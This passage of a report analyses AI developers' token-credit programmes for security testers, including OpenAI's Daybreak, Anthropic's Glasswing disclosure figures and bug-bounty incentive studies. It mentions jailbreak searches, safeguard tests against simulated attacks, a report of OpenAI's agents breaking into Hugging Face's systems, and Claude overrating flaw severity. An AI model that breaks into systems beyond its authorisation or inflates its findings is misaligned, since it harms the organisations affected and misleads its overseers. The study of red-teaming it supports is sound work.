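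Free access can create a security problem because nobody receives a bill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had free use of some developers' models for its research. The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens* reports that a METR researcher accidentally exposed the key to the organisation's account, and that attackers used $600,000 worth of tokens before METR noticed. METR's staff missed the signs because they were used to odd error messages from their own large tests. A $1,000 credit would have run out long before then. A developer that offers unbilled access can get the same protection by setting a spending limit for each tester and raising it on request.

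## What have the largest credit programmes shown?

OpenAI and Anthropic have made their largest credit commitments to defenders who use a model to find and fix flaws in other software. These commitments reach $1 billion, while a researcher who wants to test the models themselves can usually get about $1,000.

The large programmes can show how many flaws a capable team finds with free use of a strong model, and what happens to those flaws afterwards. They are much weaker evidence that credits persuade people to start testing. Most recipients maintain the software they examine, so they had reason to look for flaws anyway, and neither company has compared them with similar teams that paid for their tokens. The results also show little about how many jailbreaks or prompt injections testers would find with the same money.

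### OpenAI's $10 million and $1 billion

In February 2026 OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security workers easier access to its models' hacking abilities once they verify their identity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also announced $10 million in credits for OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme. OpenAI wanted to give them to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure. OpenAI still requires users with trusted access to follow its usage policies, and forbids them to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation. It does not appear to have published how many flaws the credits helped find or fix.

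Seven months later OpenAI committed 100 times as much, offering $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak that it aimed for defenders to use within six months. The offer starts in the United States and gives priority to organisations with few security staff, such as water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Open-source maintainers, who look after a shared project's code, can also apply, but The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* notes that OpenAI has not defined which independent projects qualify. Applicants explain what they protect and how credits would help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor model access.

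OpenAI's $1 billion is hard to compare with a cash grant. OpenAI describes it in one place as subsidised access and in another as also covering training, technical support and partnerships. Recipients of subsidised access may also have to pay part of the price themselves. In a related offer that month, OpenAI gave verified government bodies half-price use of Daybreak Blue but kept Daybreak Red at the standard price.

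The six months run until early March 2027, and OpenAI has not yet reported results. The closest available evidence is from an earlier offer of up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help, which OpenAI made after attacks on American water systems. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code, write patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running, but does not say how many flaws they fixed.

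About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval to use Daybreak in September. If OpenAI divided the whole $1 billion equally among them, each would get about $500,000, enough for about 30,000 of the agent runs costed earlier, even at Daybreak Red's price. A small water utility would struggle to read the results of that many runs, and acting on them would be harder still.

### Project Glasswing

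Anthropic's programme has produced far more data. On 7 April 2026, the company gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the full $100 million would buy 3.2 million agent runs of the size used earlier. The same number of tokens on Fable 5.2 would now cost $32 million, so the face value of a credit depends heavily on the price the developer sets.

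In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that an attack on most of the partners' code could affect more than 100 million people.

Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found more than 100,000 flaws. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* gives a fuller figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 33,000 of them critical or high in severity. Anthropic got these numbers by surveying some of its partners. Fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the 129,000 the partners have fixed.

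If the partners spent the full $100 million, each verified flaw cost about $775 in credits, compared with roughly $4,000 per vulnerability for Google's 2020 research grants. But Anthropic has not said how much the partners spent, and credits, unlike Google's cash, do not cover the wages of the engineers who checked the results.

Free tokens also probably did not motivate the partners to act. Apple and Microsoft could have paid for tokens, but they could not buy access to Mythos Preview anywhere. Mozilla's experience suggests that the model made a large difference. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla's developers found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as they had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Price probably matters more to volunteer projects than to large companies, but Anthropic has not published separate results for the two groups.

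### From suspected flaws to repaired ones

The most detailed figures come from a different part of the project, in which Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers. Because Anthropic did the searching, the figures show what happens when a model makes flaws easy to find, but not how people respond to credits.

The May column in the table comes from Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), in which Coopersmith copied counts from the company's website. Most of the November column comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

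| Stage | 22 May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 (217 in the public ledger) |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send everything without checking it first, so the reported flaws include some that had not been confirmed. The May review figures cover only flaws that the model had rated high or critical.

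Anthropic has published two counts of the repairs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported the higher count, 629, at the end of November. The lower count, 217, comes from the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, noticed a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches and its ledger 202. Garrity suspects in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that nobody reviews the ledger carefully. The lower count probably misses some repairs, because he has traced 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

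The choice of denominator affects the repair rate even more. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings to get a rate of 0.6%, which it calls "a staggering failure". But maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087. Maintainers had patched between 4% and 12% of those, depending on the count. This is still low, though up from 6% in May if the higher count is right.

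Anthropic gave three explanations in May: many reports were recent, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an overloaded system. The first explanation is now weaker, because by mid-November some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without a public disclosure. Anthropic gave the maintainers 30 more days.

Outsiders have found the data hard to check. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is reasonable, because publishing them would help attackers, but that does not explain a discrepancy in the totals. Between late August and early November, the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368, while the number confirmed as valid rose by 1,433. Anthropic must have reclassified some older findings or changed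 how it counts them.

A valid finding is not necessarily useful. Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Claude also tends to exaggerate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

### Who checks the findings and writes the patches?

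At first Anthropic relied on six outside security firms, with some help from its own staff, to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. This kept many false alarms away from maintainers but was slow. From late August to early November, the model produced almost nine new candidate flaws for each one that people reviewed. At the reviewers' pace, checking the remaining 31,590 candidates would take more than four years, even if the model found nothing else.

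In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends vulnerability reports to participating open-source projects before any person has reviewed them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the bottleneck was how many findings the company's staff could validate. The service moves that work to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that the service is designed for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It therefore does little for projects that are overwhelmed.

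Daniel Stenberg, a maintainer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still needed a decision. VulnCheck treats these results as a reason to doubt the 94.2% rate. The curl results are not directly comparable with that rate, because it covers findings that Anthropic selected for human review, and one project's maintainers may define a vulnerability more narrowly than an outside reviewer. Still, someone at curl had to read all 34 reports to find that most needed no security fix.

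Teams repair flaws faster when they own the code. By May, companies had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, a speed Anthropic attributed largely to their fixing their own software. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An open-source project may instead depend on volunteers, who have to understand a stranger's report and make sure the patch doesn't break anything for other users.

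Those volunteers will have less time from January 2027, when Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic argues that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so secrecy now protects users for less time. It will supply a suggested patch where it can and agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch in May, so a 30-day limit leaves enough time to patch one, but not much for a volunteer who receives several at once.

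At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic donated $4 million in cash to help with this work, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. These organisations support maintainers, but Anthropic did not say how much of the money would reach individuals. Its later $35 million Defender Advantage Fund covers patching as well as scanning, but Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) specifies that the fund consists entirely of credits. Across the two programmes, Anthropic has promised about $34 in credits for every dollar in cash. OpenAI includes maintainers in its $1 billion offer but mentions no cash for them.

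Credits can pay for a model to draft and test a patch, but not for a maintainer to take a week off other work to decide whether it is right. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

### The Cyber Verification Program

That same month Anthropic merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards on its models for approved security workers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and Todd explains who can apply for each.

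| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators, small security firms, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised simulated attacks |
| Specialized Access | Verified organisations, reviewed with the US government; includes existing Glasswing members | Testing power grids, telecom networks, flight systems and similar targets |

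Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. The company tested the tiers on simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Its safeguards stopped 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. Under Red Team Access, the model completed 34 attacks, the same number as without safeguards.

The new programme is open to far more people than Glasswing was, including individual researchers, but it offers them permission without a token allowance.

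### Why do testers of AI models get less?

Neither company has published the total credit it gives for testing AI systems themselves. The known awards are small by comparison with the largest programmes. Glasswing's $100 million would fund 100,000 research grants of $1,000, and OpenAI's $1 billion would fund a million. This comparison leaves out Anthropic's unbilled access for bounty participants and its support for researchers who build tests of models' hacking skills, neither of which has a published dollar value.

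Some of the difference may be reasonable. A jailbreak search of 10,000 prompts costs $280 on Fable 5.2, while a thorough scan of an operating system could take thousands of agent runs. There are also many more organisations with software to defend than there are people trying to break AI safeguards.

The developers justify their priorities by pointing to the threat to other people's software. Anthropic predicted in June that many rival companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months and might release them without adequate safeguards. It wanted defenders to find the flaws first, starting with the code that the most people depend on. OpenAI makes a similar argument about a limited "defender's window", and says it is starting with organisations that have great responsibility but little money for security.

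They also have commercial reasons. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that selective access lets the companies earn money from powerful models while keeping them away from attackers. A utility that builds its security work around Daybreak during six subsidised months may well keep paying for it afterwards, whereas a researcher who breaks a safeguard gives the developer a problem to fix.

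In June, Anthropic named safety testers among the groups it would prioritise in a future expansion of Glasswing, but the programme that replaced Glasswing in October has no tier for them.

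## What do credits encourage testers to do?

A $1,000 credit makes no difference to Apple, but it can decide whether an independent tester looks for flaws in a model at all. A short calculation shows when it will. Let p be the tester's chance of making a finding that earns a bounty, B the size of the bounty, m the bill for model use, and t the value of the tester's time. The search is worth starting if

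pB − m − t > 0

Suppose a tester has a one-in-ten chance of earning a $10,000 bounty, would use $600 worth of tokens, and values the time at $700. The expected payment is $1,000 and the costs are $1,300, so the tester expects to lose $300 and doesn't search. If the developer supplies the tokens, the tester expects to gain $300.

The developer could also attract this tester with a larger bounty. The tester pays the $600 every time but collects the bounty only one time in ten, so the bounty would have to rise by m/p, or $6,000, to $16,000 to give the same expected gain of $300.

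The two offers are equally good on average, but the larger bounty is riskier because nine times out of ten the tester finds nothing and has still spent $600 in cash. Many bug hunters could not easily afford that loss. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 159 bug hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*. Of the 115 who gave their annual bounty income, 33 earned less than about $1,000.

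Credits matter much less when model usage costs little compared with the value of the tester's time. Participants in Anthropic's public jailbreak demo spent an average of 11 hours each and would have used about $25 worth of tokens at current prices, so free access could have swayed only those who were already close to taking part. The three Hacktron researchers' time was probably also worth more than the tokens they used. Credits matter more to a tester who pays $10 for each agent run.

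In practice, nobody knows p in advance. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes the amount of work, the number of competitors and the chance of a duplicate report as uncertain. Testers who overestimate their chances will take part without credits, and some who underestimate them will stay away even with credits.

### Free tokens and automated testers

Suppose someone writes a script that makes a model search for flaws and file reports automatically. The script has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a finding that earns a reward, but it takes almost none of its owner's time.

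| Expected gain or loss | Careful tester (p = 0.1, t = $700) | Automated tester (p = 0.01, t near $0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for tokens, $10,000 bounty | −$300 | −$500 |
| Free tokens, $10,000 bounty | +$300 | +$100 |
| Pays for tokens, $16,000 bounty | +$300 | −$440 |

Free tokens attract both testers, while the larger bounty attracts only the careful one. Raising the bounty is worth more to testers who are more likely to succeed, whereas a credit is worth $600 to anyone who would otherwise have to buy the tokens. If tokens are free and testers give up nothing by spending their time, even a tiny chance of a bounty makes the search worthwhile.

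This is expensive for the developer, which would give away $6,000 in credits for each finding by careful testers and $60,000 for each by automated ones. Its staff would also have to triage whatever the other 99 automated searches produced, when bounty programmes already receive many worthless AI-written reports.

A small first grant limits what the developer spends on automated testers. If everyone starts with $100, a hundred of these testers cost the developer $10,000 in credits instead of $60,000. But the careful tester would still have to pay for the other $500 of tokens and would expect to lose $200. In this example, a single grant has to exceed $300 to attract that tester.

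The developer can solve this problem by adding more credit after a valid report. The first $100 then has to buy enough testing to produce something the developer can check, such as a minor flaw or a jailbreak that works on some of the questions. Careful testers will qualify for more credit far more often than automated ones. The method works badly for flaws that give no sign until the search is nearly finished.

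A third option is to require testers to have a track record. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that public programmes on HackerOne attracted 3.5 times as many hackers as invitation-only ones, but received about ten times as many invalid reports. Selecting testers this way therefore saves a lot of triage, but it also shuts out capable newcomers, who need the credits most because they have not yet earned any bounties.

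A discount would keep out the automated tester without any vetting. With 60% off, both testers would pay $240 for their tokens. The careful tester would expect to gain $60, and the automated tester would expect to lose $140. The discount would also keep out a student with no budget.

### What a credit costs the developer

A $600 credit costs the developer less than $600 to supply, because list prices include a profit. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* reports on OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models. This margin rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to 70% in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI 'Compute Margin' Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*. If the same margin applies to a tester's tokens, $600 in credits costs OpenAI about $180.

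The true figure could be quite different. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) applies the 70% margin to API prices, but the original measurement covers all paying users, including ChatGPT subscribers. The measurement is also more than a year old, and OpenAI has since released new models at new prices. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic had a lower margin than OpenAI on paying customers, so a dollar of Anthropic credit probably cost more to supply.

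Some estimates of OpenAI's margin are much lower. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion running its models between August and December 2025, against revenue of $6 billion. At that ratio, a $600 credit would cost OpenAI $400. Much of the difference probably comes from people who use ChatGPT without paying. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates the cost of serving them at $2.9 billion and includes it in a gross margin of 33%. Giving credits to a tester does not add to that cost, so $180 is the better estimate of what the credit costs.

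The cost also depends on how busy the developer's computers are. If some would otherwise sit idle, a tester's requests cost little more than the electricity. If customers want all the available capacity, the developer has to turn away a paying customer to serve the tester, giving up as much as the full $600. It could instead take the capacity from its own research, but the cost of delaying an experiment is hard to estimate.

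OpenAI faced this choice in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that OpenAI's investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, which outside experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI may have taken this capacity from its research budget instead of buying more. Michael Dalton, an engineer at OpenAI, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

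Credits cost the developer the most when the recipient would have bought the tokens anyway. The developer then loses $600 in revenue and saves nothing, since it would have run the same requests either way. If a quarter of recipients are in this position and the rest cost $180 each, the average cost is $285 per recipient.

Credits can still be cheaper than a larger bounty. Ten careful testers use $1,800 in tokens, at $180 each, and produce one finding on average. Including the $10,000 bounty, that finding costs the developer $11,800. It would cost $16,000 with the larger bounty, but a finding by automated testers using free tokens costs $28,000.

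If both kinds of tester take part, credits remain cheaper than the larger bounty as long as at least 22% of recipients are careful testers. If checking each tester's work costs another $100, that share has to be at least a third. If computing capacity is so scarce that a $600 credit costs the full $600 to provide, credits cost the same as the larger bounty when every recipient is a careful tester, and more otherwise.

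### Credits as the prize

Developers can also use credits to reward a result. For the same spending, the winner gets more from a credit than from cash if the credit is worth more to the winner than it costs the developer. If credits cost a developer 30% of their face value, it can offer either a $1,000 credit or $300 in cash for the same cost. A winner with a large project planned might value the credit at $800 and prefer it. Someone who would use only $100 worth of tokens would be better off with the cash.

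OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest*, which ran from 30 November to 31 December 2022, offered up to 20 prizes of $500 in API credits for feedback on ChatGPT's harmful or untruthful answers. Each person could win only once, however many reports they sent in. A third of the score was for showing risks that could arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", so entrants had little reason to spend their time on elaborate jailbreaks.

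The rules also made winners responsible for any income tax on the prize. At a tax rate of 20%, a winner would owe $100 on a $500 credit and $5,000 on a $25,000 credit. The larger bill could be a serious problem for a student, because it could not be paid in credits.

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Challenge asked for unusual but plausible ways in which people might misuse advanced AI. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a prize of $25,000 in API credits for each of the ten best entries. At a 70% margin, the $250,000 in credits would have cost the company $75,000. OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage.

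About 70% of the entrants emphasised persuasion, including political influence and online radicalisation. None of the nine winning titles that OpenAI listed is about persuasion. Their subjects include prompt injection, ransomware, and interference with a patient's medicine dose. Most entrants worked on the same subject despite the large prize, although OpenAI could correct for this by rewarding uniqueness.

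The number of entries is weak evidence that credits appeal to testers. OpenAI also promised to publish novel ideas and to look for future employees among the best entrants, and either promise might have attracted people who had no use for $25,000 in credits. Describing a threat, even with a small demonstration, also takes less time than a long search for a universal jailbreak.

A developer can make credits more useful by matching them to how the winner already uses its models. In a 2025 contest for projects made with Claude, Anthropic's *Built with Claude Contest Official Rules* set each of three prizes at $600 in either subscriptions or API credits, depending on the winner's existing plan. This wasn't a security contest, but the same arrangement would help a tester who uses a subscription instead of the API.

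Outside AI, United Airlines has run a bug bounty that pays in air miles. The Register's *United Airlines bug bounty shells out 1.8M miles for three flaws* (2015) lists rewards of 50,000 miles for a flaw that lets attackers run scripts in a visitor's browser, 250,000 for one that bypasses a login, and a million for one that lets them run code on United's own systems. International Business Times valued a million miles at $25,000, or 16 economy-class round trips between London and New York.

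A million airline miles is worth its full value only to someone who wants to fly a lot. Olivier Beg, a 19-year-old researcher in the Netherlands, earned a million miles from United by reporting 20 security flaws. He used 60,000 of them to fly to Las Vegas for hacker conferences (Fortune, 2016). The remaining 940,000 would be worth much less to him if he seldom travelled. Giving away an empty seat costs United little, but giving away a seat on a full flight costs it a fare. An AI developer that gives away model access faces similar costs.

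### How bug hunters respond to higher rewards

The best evidence on how testers respond to incentives comes from cash bounties for ordinary software. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards for its least sensitive systems unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, who all had posts at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Their data covered 957 bugs from 487 people. They also looked at two other Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

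They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in average pay. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling average pay doubles the number of bugs.

| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
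| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| Exceptional quality ("high merit") | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |

For bugs in Google's most sensitive systems, the elasticity was 7.24, but the interval was wide (2.2 to more than 32) because there were few such bugs. The published changes imply about six in the 18 months before rewards increased and about 20 in the six months after. This large change is the study's strongest evidence that the higher rewards caused an improvement. For bugs of all types, the researchers could not rule out that reports would have risen anyway.

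The increase did not bring in more newcomers each month, but it attracted a small, unusually productive group. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, who depend on the income, from people who come across a bug while using Google's products. These users need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but offering more than that changes little.

Sridhar and Ng found a similarly weak response to higher bounties across many companies. They analysed HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 50,000 valid reports, and estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that doubling the bounty would bring in only 10% to 20% more valid reports. Their estimate is probably too low because they had no data on severity and so could not separate the effect of higher pay from the greater difficulty of finding serious bugs. Ng worked for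 HackerOne, which benefits from the conclusion that companies with small budgets can run a successful bounty. However, HackerOne's own programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that the best hackers were more sensitive to pay than beginners.

In the example at the start of this section, a $600 credit was worth as much to the careful tester as a 60% increase in the bounty. If testers responded to the credit as they would to the larger bounty, an elasticity of 0.2 would mean about 12% more findings, and an elasticity of 1.34 would mean about 80% more exceptional findings. These are rough estimates, because credits might have a larger effect on people who cannot afford the tokens and almost none on professionals who can.

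Neither study measured the effect of credits. Wang and colleagues excluded bugs linked to Google's grants and live events from their data, but they mention that a large grant to a few top researchers in December 2024 drew attention away from the ordinary programme. Jack Cable, a leading hacker on HackerOne, told Sridhar and Ng that he liked Google's practice of paying established researchers a retainer as well as bounties. Experienced testers therefore seem to respond to advance payment, at least when it is in cash.

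There is also a theoretical case for helping testers with their tools. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a simulation, built with researchers from MIT, of how attackers and defenders discover the same flaws. In the simulation, giving defenders better tools was a more efficient way to find flaws that attackers already knew about than paying more people to search by hand, especially in mature software. HackerOne also warned that six-figure bounties could tempt developers to leave the jobs in which they fix bugs. The case for better tools applies well to credits for using a model as a tool. But the simulation predates current AI models, which attackers can use too, and it has little bearing on tests in which the model is the target.

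### What else do bug hunters want?

Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, then had 159 bug hunters rate the resulting factors and interviewed 24. They used the ratings to calculate how often people would prefer one benefit to another, and gave each benefit a score. Money scored highest at 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. Protection from legal action scored 0.118, and reputation was near the bottom.

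Non-monetary rewards scored lowest, at 0.013. They included subscriptions, the nearest thing to credits in the survey. If one benefit scores twice as high as another, the method predicts that people will rank it higher two times out of three. By the same rule, people would rank money above non-monetary rewards about 94% of the time.

The result is a reason for developers to be cautious about replacing cash prizes with credits, but it is less relevant to credits that testers receive before they start. The survey grouped subscriptions with hardware and company merchandise, and merchandise does not help testers find bugs. Its first responses also date from 2019, when few bug hunters had any reason to pay for a large language model.

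The high score for learning suggests that credits have a benefit the formula leaves out. If a tester values what they will learn at $200, the careful search with free tokens is worth $500 to them instead of $300. Some people will use credits to practise on a model even when they have little hope of a bounty. They may find little at first, but some could become skilled testers.

People also consider more than the reward when they choose a programme. Scope scored highest, at 0.156, ahead of expected reward (0.120) and familiarity with the technology (0.113). Many interviewees preferred a broad scope because it gave them more places to find a bug. A developer that offers generous credits but accepts only a narrow class of jailbreak may therefore attract fewer testers than it expects.

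### When more testers compete for the same flaws

So far the calculation has treated p, each tester's chance of a bounty, as fixed, but it falls as others join because most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much this matters, because lockdowns and layoffs gave many people more free time, which lowered t for thousands of testers at once.

In *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022) studied the effect on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform that competes with HackerOne. They compared March to May 2020 with the same months in 2017–2019 and 2021. Many new researchers joined and the number of valid reports rose sharply, but most of the additional reports were duplicates. The share of valid reports that earned money fell from about 36% in 2019 to 16% in 2020, then recovered in 2021. The 2020 fall alone lowered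 the average payment per valid report by 55%, according to a summary by CEPR, the economics research network that published the study.

Issuing many credits could have the same effect by lowering m. If the credits attracted so many people that the careful tester's chance of a bounty fell from 10% to 5%, the expected payment would drop to $500, which is less than the $700 the tester's time is worth. The tester would then stay away even with free tokens. The people most likely to remain would be those who place no monetary value on their time.

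There would have been less duplication if testers had had more software to test. Zrahia and colleagues calculate that paid reports would have more than doubled in 2020 if companies had opened enough new programmes to keep the odds of payment at their usual level. An AI developer that gives out more credits could likewise widen the scope of testing, or assign different safeguards to different testers. It could also pay something for a duplicate submitted within a few days of the first report.

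### Where the credits go

A credit holder can often gain more by using the credit for other work than for testing. With free tokens, the careful tester expects to gain $300 from the search. But if the same tester was about to spend $600 on tokens for a commercial project, using the credit there saves the full $600. Testing is the better choice only if using the credit for other work would be worth less than $300 to the tester.

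The developer can reduce this temptation by offering free test access instead of credits, as Anthropic does with the alias that bounty participants may use only for red-teaming. It could also check how recipients use their credits, which is easier when the model is the target because repeated jailbreak attempts look different from ordinary use. But someone using a model to search code for flaws may send much the same requests as a programmer fixing their own product.

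Testers with free access and no spending limit have no reason to economise. They might use the most expensive model for every step or ignore the savings from caching. A fixed credit gives them some reason to limit waste, because inefficient runs use it up sooner.

Credits also affect which company's model people test. Suppose two developers offer the same $10,000 bounty, but only one supplies free tokens. The careful tester expects to gain $300 from testing the free model. Testing the other model would match that only if the chance of a paid finding were 16%, compared with 10% on the free model. The tester may therefore choose the free model even if the other one has more flaws.

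The evidence on how readily testers switch is mixed. When Google raised its top rewards, the share of reports about moderately sensitive systems fell from roughly 29% to 14%. But few people moved between Google's separate programmes, probably because each required knowledge of different software. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect of new HackerOne programmes on how many reports existing ones received. Switching between chat models is presumably easier, since a tester can try the same jailbreak on several in an afternoon.

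Testers who use a model as a tool have a similar reason to favour the one they can use for free. For example, a tester with OpenAI credits may use GPT-6.2 Astra to look for flaws in an image program when a rival's model would have found more. The program's maintainers then hear about fewer bugs, and may have no way of knowing that another model would have found others.

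## How do credits compare with a conventional bug bounty?

In a conventional bug bounty, testers pay for their own search and earn a reward only if they find something. OpenAI's bounty, which has run on the Bugcrowd platform since April 2023, covers flaws in the company's products and servers but excludes most flaws in the models themselves.

### From a report to a payment

Suppose a tester changes an account number in a request to ChatGPT's servers and sees the title of a stranger's conversation. The 2024 version of OpenAI's rules requires the tester to stop there, report the flaw immediately and delete any copy of the stranger's data. Testers may use only their own accounts and test only systems within the published scope, so a safer way to look for this flaw is to open two accounts and try to read one from the other.

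The tester submits the report through Bugcrowd, without conditions. Anyone who threatens to publish unless OpenAI pays loses the protection of the safe harbor.

OpenAI usually starts from Bugcrowd's standard severity rating for each type of flaw, but can raise or lower it depending on how likely or harmful an attack seems. It promises a detailed explanation to anyone whose finding it downgrades. Findings that Bugcrowd classes as informational earn nothing.

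Under its duplicate rule, OpenAI promises recognition only to the first person to report a flaw, and only if the report leads to a change in its code or configuration. Someone who independently found the same account-number flaw and reported it a day later would have done just as much work, but would not be promised recognition.

Testers must keep the details confidential until OpenAI allows them to publish, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. When OpenAI publishes an advisory about a flaw, it will name the tester on request.

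### What OpenAI has paid

OpenAI's bug bounty offered up to $20,000 per reward at launch. By mid-June 2023, more than 4,500 people had signed up, and OpenAI had accepted 50 vulnerabilities and paid an average of about $786 for each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, thought the low number of vulnerabilities made sense because OpenAI had relatively few systems exposed to the internet.

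In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty to $100,000, as Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. The increase did little for the typical tester. A year later, the average payment over the previous three months was $590.95, and OpenAI had rewarded 417 bugs in total, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The maximum had grown from about 25 times the average payment to about 170 times.

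A tester who pays $10 per agent run would need one finding that earns the average bounty in every 59 runs just to recover token costs.

OpenAI also changed its ordinary rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex now earn a base award of up to $30,000, and an exceptional critical finding can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The bonuses are for high-quality reports and loyalty, so they favour skilled testers who return over people who submit many weak reports.

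The increase came too late for the Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI in July. OpenAI is topping up bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement, but it paid Hacktron on 1 September, before that period began. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the team spent almost $3,000 on tokens. That left about $3,500 of its $6,500 bounty for three people. Free use of Claude would have nearly doubled what the team kept.

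### Why flaws in models fit badly

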